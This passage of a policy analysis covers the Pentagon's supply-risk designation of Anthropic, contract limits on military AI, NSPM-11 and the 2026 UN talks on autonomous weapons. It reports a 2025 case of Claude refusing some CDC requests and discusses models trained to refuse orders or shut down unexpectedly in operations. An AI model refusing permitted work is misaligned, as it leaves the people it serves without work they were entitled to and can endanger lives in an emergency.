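The designation upheld in Washington therefore remains in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. When the article appeared on 20 November, the court had not announced a decision on the request for rehearing.

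### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In the San Francisco case, the company gave evidence that once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what users ask it. The two limits existed only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcing them. The government did not rebut this evidence and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

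The Washington majority focused on future versions of Anthropic's model. Anthropic shapes how each new model behaves through training, and the department can't keep using an old one forever. The department does depend on Anthropic in this way, as it would on any AI supplier, including those that accept "any lawful use". A company could sign that clause and still train its next model to refuse certain orders. Lin noted that the government, in its own filings, described this risk as existing "regardless of DoW's contractual rights" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department).

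The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use. This gives the department some protection, though they might miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual situations.

Unwanted refusals do happen. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone there suspected malice. But if a model refused in a similar way during an attack, people could die before anyone fixed it. The Washington majority described this kind of failure as "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

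The government's most worrying evidence came from a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the offer was meant to add flexibility but would have put a company executive in the chain of command for any operation that needed an exception. A fixed limit would be easier for the military to plan around, because a commander who knows that Claude won't direct a drone attack can use something else.

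Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports linked the incident to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or the operation's legality. Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

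### Other suppliers

On the day of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. Amodei wrote to Anthropic's staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department was "safety theater", according to an article the government submitted to the San Francisco court. He was criticising a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's exclusion, so his criticism is weak evidence about how well the layer works.

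If the safety layer is software that can block requests, it could in principle interrupt an operation, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do. If the Pentagon is worried mainly that AI will stop working in battle, it would have more reason to object to the software than to the contract terms.

In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hegseth's January order covers any contract for AI services, so if officials follow it, new agreements with Google, OpenAI and their competitors should all include "any lawful use" language. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

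Other companies now have less freedom to refuse. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic was arguing its own case, but a company with large government contracts would have to take the risk seriously.

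### Contract terms under NSPM-11

Trump extended the policy on suppliers in NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. According to *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026), the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. Agencies may do so "for default or for convenience". When the government ends a contract for convenience, it normally pays for work already done. When it ends one for default, it treats the supplier as having broken the contract, and the supplier may have to pay the extra cost of hiring a replacement.

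Agencies can obtain limited waivers for pressing needs. The likely example is the National Security Agency, which was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model. Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, told Freedberg that the memorandum could give the administration a "do-over" if it lost in court.

The memorandum's requirements on the chain of command and controllability also largely rule out a supplier disabling or altering a system during an operation without the military's consent, though someone in the military still needs to be able to stop the system.

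When the government removes suppliers' limits, the directive, which the department can rewrite, becomes the main written restriction on autonomous weapons beyond the law.

### The government's argument

The government's central claim is that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April, according to MeriTalk. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that a supplier can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

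This is a good argument about who should command an army. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a company that can forbid autonomous weapons today could forbid something more popular tomorrow. The argument justifies the Pentagon in buying from another supplier, which nobody disputed and which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with. But it doesn't justify trying to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, because a company doesn't take command of anything by refusing to sell a product for a particular use.

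The government also relies on the law to set limits. That works well where the law is specific, but no US statute defines how much human judgement an attack requires. If Congress enacted the Senate committee's rule on human judgement, "any lawful use" would exclude uses that break it, and a supplier would have less reason to add its own rule.

The claim that no supplier should be able to switch off a weapon in war is right. This requirement concerns how engineers build and install a system, and according to the evidence in San Francisco, Claude already met it. It doesn't rule out a contract that excludes certain uses, since a commander can know about those exclusions months before a battle.

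### The supplier's argument

Anthropic's claim that the law lags behind the technology is more convincing for surveillance than for weapons. A government can now analyse scattered public data about millions of people at once, which lawmakers may never have considered. For weapons, the law of war already applies to every attack, and the Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy since 2012. Even where there is a gap, it doesn't follow that a company should fill it, since Congress could do so.

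Anthropic's claim to know the model's failures is stronger. It trained Claude and studies how it goes wrong, while Pentagon officials have complained that suppliers reveal too little about their models for testers to judge them properly. The warning was also costly for Anthropic, which says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business. Companies seldom exaggerate their products' faults when it loses them that much business, though Anthropic may also value a reputation for caution.

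But Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, and it may not know which sensors a weapon has or how many civilians live near its targets. The department knows more about those things. Anthropic's general doubts should count for less if Claude performed well in thousands of realistic trials of a particular weapon. They should also count for less as models improve, because Amodei's statement was about "today’s technology".

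The judges who ruled against Anthropic shared some of its doubts. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but it is an equally good reason not to let any similar model from any supplier select people to kill.

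The department could use a supplier's knowledge without giving the supplier a veto. Before the senior review of a weapon that uses a commercial model, officials could require the supplier to list the model's known failures in writing. The officials would then have to answer each one before approving the weapon. This would work only if suppliers could report failures safely, and the way Anthropic was treated gives them a reason to withhold them.

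## Human control in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Unlike a supplier's contract or a ministry's directive, a treaty could limit what other countries do with autonomous weapons, at least those that join it. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to draft an international text on them by 2028, but did not agree on whether it will be legally binding.

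### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980 with 128 member states. Most of its rules are in five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The laser protocol had 111 members in May 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite that protocol because states agreed on it in 1995, before armies had started using such lasers.

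Members decide by consensus, which in the CCW means that any one of them can block a proposal, including a proposal to start negotiations. The main argument for the rule is that limits on a weapon do the most good when they bind the countries that own it. A protocol that the United States, Russia and China all accepted would cover far more autonomous weapons than one they ignored.

But the rule also gives reluctant states power over texts they may never accept. A state can demand weaker wording in exchange for its agreement and then decline to join the protocol. Varella (2024), in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, called this "the minority rule" after a week of talks in which a few states had delayed the others.

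The CCW's members held three informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any member can attend and which also works by consensus.

### From "human-machine interaction" to "judgement and control"

In 2019 the states endorsed 11 guiding principles from the expert group. One is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Another is that "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that weapons comply with international law. Other principles call for legal reviews of new weapons, protection against hackers and terrorists, and care not to describe machines as if they were people.

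Nearly everyone could accept the phrase "human-machine interaction" because it requires neither human judgement about using force nor human control of the weapon. It covers both a gunner who steers a missile by joystick and an engineer who set a recognition threshold two years before the attack. The principles also didn't make any weapon illegal.

Many states then supported banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but they disagreed about which to ban. In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and weapons that target people. The 2022 proposal by France, Germany and five other European states would ban only weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The ICRC's version would ban the quadcopters in the reported Ukrainian test, but the European one might allow them, since a commander had chosen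 the area and sent them.

A narrower version would ban only weapons that nobody could use in line with existing law. That would change little, because using such a weapon is already unlawful.

Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that by autumn 2021 most members wanted a new binding instrument, while a minority argued that existing law was enough. The review conference that December did not agree to negotiate one. Two years later the states gave the expert group a more modest task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed text, binding or not, so the group could work on the contents without deciding whether they would be legally binding.

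The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions. Its central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the Americans' "judgement", the campaigners' "control" and Britain's "context-appropriate". Because the phrase included both judgement and control, the attack by the jammed drone, which showed judgement without control, might fail this test while passing the American one. "Context-appropriate" still left room to argue that the attack passed.

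The definition of an autonomous weapon also changed. In late 2024 the draft covered weapons that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without human intervention. By 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) used "identify, select, and engage". Suppose an officer marks four rocket launchers in an orchard and a munition picks one of them. The older wording could cover the munition because it selects its target, but it is less clear that the newer wording does, because the officer had already identified the launchers.

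States also disagreed about whether to keep the word "lethal". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among those that insisted on keeping it, while Brazil, Ireland, Norway, Switzerland and many others considered it unnecessary. The latter pointed out that the law of war doesn't classify weapons by whether they kill, and that an autonomous weapon can also wound people or destroy a building. They have the better argument, since a drone that targets empty vehicles can make the same mistakes as one that targets occupied ones.

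Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft grew anyway. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries and called the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026, more than 70 states had taken this position, 66 of them CCW members, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

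### The report of September 2026

In January 2026 some participants complained that the latest draft omitted the group's previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Without that wording, the text would contain less about whether a weapon works as its users expect, which the testing rules in national policies are meant to check.

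As the final session opened, the chair said of the delegates' task, "Nothing less, but also nothing more," according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

The report contains a fair amount of practical guidance. In 日本時事新聞's account, it calls on states to:

- operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control;
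- limit the types of target, the scale of the operation, its duration and its area;
- make it possible to stop or disable the weapons, as far as feasible;
- guard against biased data and models, and against automation bias.

It also repeats the 2019 principle that responsibility can't pass to a machine.

This account doesn't mention a general requirement for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The nearest equivalent it describes is command and control, which is weaker because a general has command and control over the unit that launches a munition even if nobody can influence the munition after launch.

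The report contains neither of the bans the ICRC wanted. In a paper for the November conference, the ICRC noted that the group had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the report "heavily watered-down" and blames the two countries. Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, but the ICRC's account also shows how much the group left out.

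The report's definition excludes weapons if the people planning or carrying out the attack decide the specific target and the timing. So it would cover the munition that searches a valley for any launcher of a certain model, but probably not the drone with the jammed radio link, whose operator chose the truck and the moment of launch. The definition also excludes software that only recommends targets. SIPRI (2025) had warned that states might be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI.

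### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. In a paper dated 4 November, the United States had proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by November of that year. A compromise proposal was for a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of meetings a year.

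On the first day of the talks, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil-society groups, and the discussions moved to an informal format, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported a large majority. Jurist, an online legal news service, describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, so the firm supporters may be fewer. If all 98 were CCW members, they would make up 77% of the membership, which is well over the two-thirds that many treaty conferences require but not enough under consensus.

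Løvold's account of the closed meetings shows how the proposal shrank:

| When | Wording on the table | What the change removed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Certainty that states would negotiate, or that the result would be a treaty |
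| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" | The assumption that new rules are needed |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The commitment to a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any promise that part of the text would be binding |
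| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

According to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026), Thöni confirmed that some countries had rejected "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead, but did not name them. Løvold reports that Russia objected to both phrases dropped at the end, and that its head of delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

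The change to "elaborate" may matter less than it seems. The UN has several times told a committee to "elaborate" a convention and got a binding treaty, most recently on cybercrime, where Russia had sponsored the original resolution. But those committees knew from the start that they were writing a convention. The removal of "protocol" from the text, hours before the change to "elaborate", was therefore more damaging.

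The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" echoed the CCW's full name, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Without those words, the experts may still propose a ban but don't have to discuss one. Thöni nevertheless told reporters that the coming talks would have to determine which weapons the law of war allows states to ban and which they can only regulate. That describes the proposal to ban some weapons and regulate the rest, which the adopted wording doesn't mention.

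### What the final document contains

日本時事新聞's description of the adopted official final document supports the main points of these reports. The document omits the word "negotiate" from its decision on autonomous weapons and leaves the legal status of the text open. It records that states failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure and dropped the opening part of their final declaration. It doesn't name the countries that objected, so the accounts of Russia's role depend on delegates and journalists.

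The conference formally approved the experts' September report and told the experts to turn its elements into a text. The text must specify which principles and requirements of the law of war apply to autonomous weapons, and how states should carry them out. The experts must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. This is some progress, because the previous mandate asked only for elements, so Løvold's complaint that the new instrument has "no clear content" is too strong.

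The expert group will meet for ten days a year, as the United States had proposed, starting on 1 March 2027. It must report to the states' annual meeting in 2028, the deadline in the compromise proposal. In the report, it must recommend a legal form for the text, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts must agree on that recommendation by consensus, as must the states to act on it, so a country that opposes a protocol will be able to block it at either stage.

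*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry calling the outcome a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate. The ministry's description fits the drafting work, but after 12 years of talks the states still haven't decided whether they want legally binding rules.

### The arguments for and against new law

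The United States said it preferred a non-binding text because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also repeated its argument that autonomy can protect civilians, and said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Technical standards benefit from being easy to revise, because a testing method from 2026 may be useless by 2031. But easy revision weakens a promise that a government may later find inconvenient. Treaties can also include procedures for updating technical details without reopening the main rules.

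Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called it "premature" to claim that the time had come for restrictions or bans. Russia repeats that existing law is enough and argues that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. CSIS concluded from its study of the V2U that Russia has probably used an autonomous drone in combat, which makes it hard to accept Russia's claim that it is too early for restrictions.

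Israel voted with Russia and the United States against the General Assembly's call for negotiations in October. In earlier talks, it argued that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy could help armed forces comply with it.

Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote the laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. The seven states with the fastest timetable wanted to settle the remaining questions during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. The European Union supported an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form open.

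The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" but saw the large number of states in favour of negotiations as a strong signal. It still wants the two bans it recommended in 2021, and limits on other autonomous weapons, partly because AI has proved able to act outside the control of its developers and users.

The disagreement about whether existing law is enough is partly about what the law should achieve. If the goal is to prevent unlawful attacks, the United States can reasonably argue that better testing and training would do more than a new treaty. But the law of war doesn't guarantee that a person controls every attack. For example, it doesn't require that someone be able to call off a drone during its flight. Supporters of a treaty are right that states would have to write a new rule to guarantee human control.

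### National principles as groundwork or substitute

National principles have helped the talks by giving diplomats something to agree on. The limits on targets, duration and area in the September report resemble those in American and British policy, and several ministries already required a way to switch weapons off, so governments could accept such measures in Geneva without changing much at home. But the influence is hard to prove, because the 2020 report by SIPRI and the ICRC recommended similar limits.

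The expert group's September report also doesn't include a ban on weapons that target people, and neither Directive 3000.09 nor the British policy has one. The powerful states accepted roughly what they already did, so their national policies acted more as a limit on what the talks could agree than as a starting point.

National policy can also change quickly. President Obama restricted American use of anti-personnel mines in 2014, President Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020, and President Biden restored most of them in 2022. Each change needed only a presidential decision, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 just as easily. States could withdraw from a treaty too, but they would have to do so openly and usually after a period of notice.

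So far, national principles have provided a basis for the practical measures and have taken the place of law on binding limits. That could change if the experts' text became a protocol in 2028, but this would require the United States and Russia to give up positions they defended in the talks.

### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block a resolution. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on one about autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

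| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals have barely changed, but the United States voted in favour in the first two years and has voted against since. On 29 October 2026 it joined Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea in opposing a resolution that called on CCW members to move to negotiations. China abstained.

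These resolutions aren't binding, and three weeks later the CCW's members did not do what this one called for. Voting for a resolution is also much easier than accepting limits on one's own weapons, so the 163 states that voted for it would not necessarily all join a treaty.

The UN General Assembly could open negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined. It can also adopt a text that a few states have blocked in a forum that requires consensus. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, and within days the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly could do this because negotiators had already finished the text. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could try the same in 2028 if the experts produce a good draft and a few states refuse to make it binding.

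### Landmines and cluster munitions

States can also negotiate outside the UN's forums, and two weapons bans reached this way each took less than two years. In May 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa the following year to sign a ban, and 122 did so in December 1997. In November 2006 a CCW conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway started a separate process three months later, and 94 countries signed a ban in December 2008.

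The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. The mine treaty still made anti-personnel mines disreputable enough to influence some countries outside it, and the United States has not used them on a large scale since 1991. War has weakened this effect. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and mines in 2024, and five European countries that border Russia began leaving the mine treaty in 2025.

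Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban than landmines. An inspector can recognise a mine, but may not be able to tell an autonomous drone from a remotely controlled one, because the two may differ only in their software. Campaigners against mines could also show governments thousands of injured civilians. Many officers doubted that mines were worth using, whereas armies facing heavy jamming increasingly want drones that can finish an attack without an operator.

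日本時事新聞 sets out the strategic objection to a treaty from Japan's point of view. If China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stayed outside, the treaty would limit Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. This objection is serious for a country that expects to fight one of those neighbours, but weaker for countries without such enemies. A ban on weapons that target people would restrict even Japan relatively little if it mainly needed autonomous defences against ships and missiles.

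Countries that want a treaty could attend the expert group until 2028 and begin talks elsewhere in the meantime, using the September report as a first draft. They would also have to decide how to fight alongside allies that don't join. The cluster munitions treaty lets its members take part in military operations with countries that still use the weapon, as long as they don't use it themselves. NATO members would probably insist on a similar clause for autonomous weapons, and negotiators would then have to decide whether a member's officers could choose the area in which an American munition searches for its own targets.
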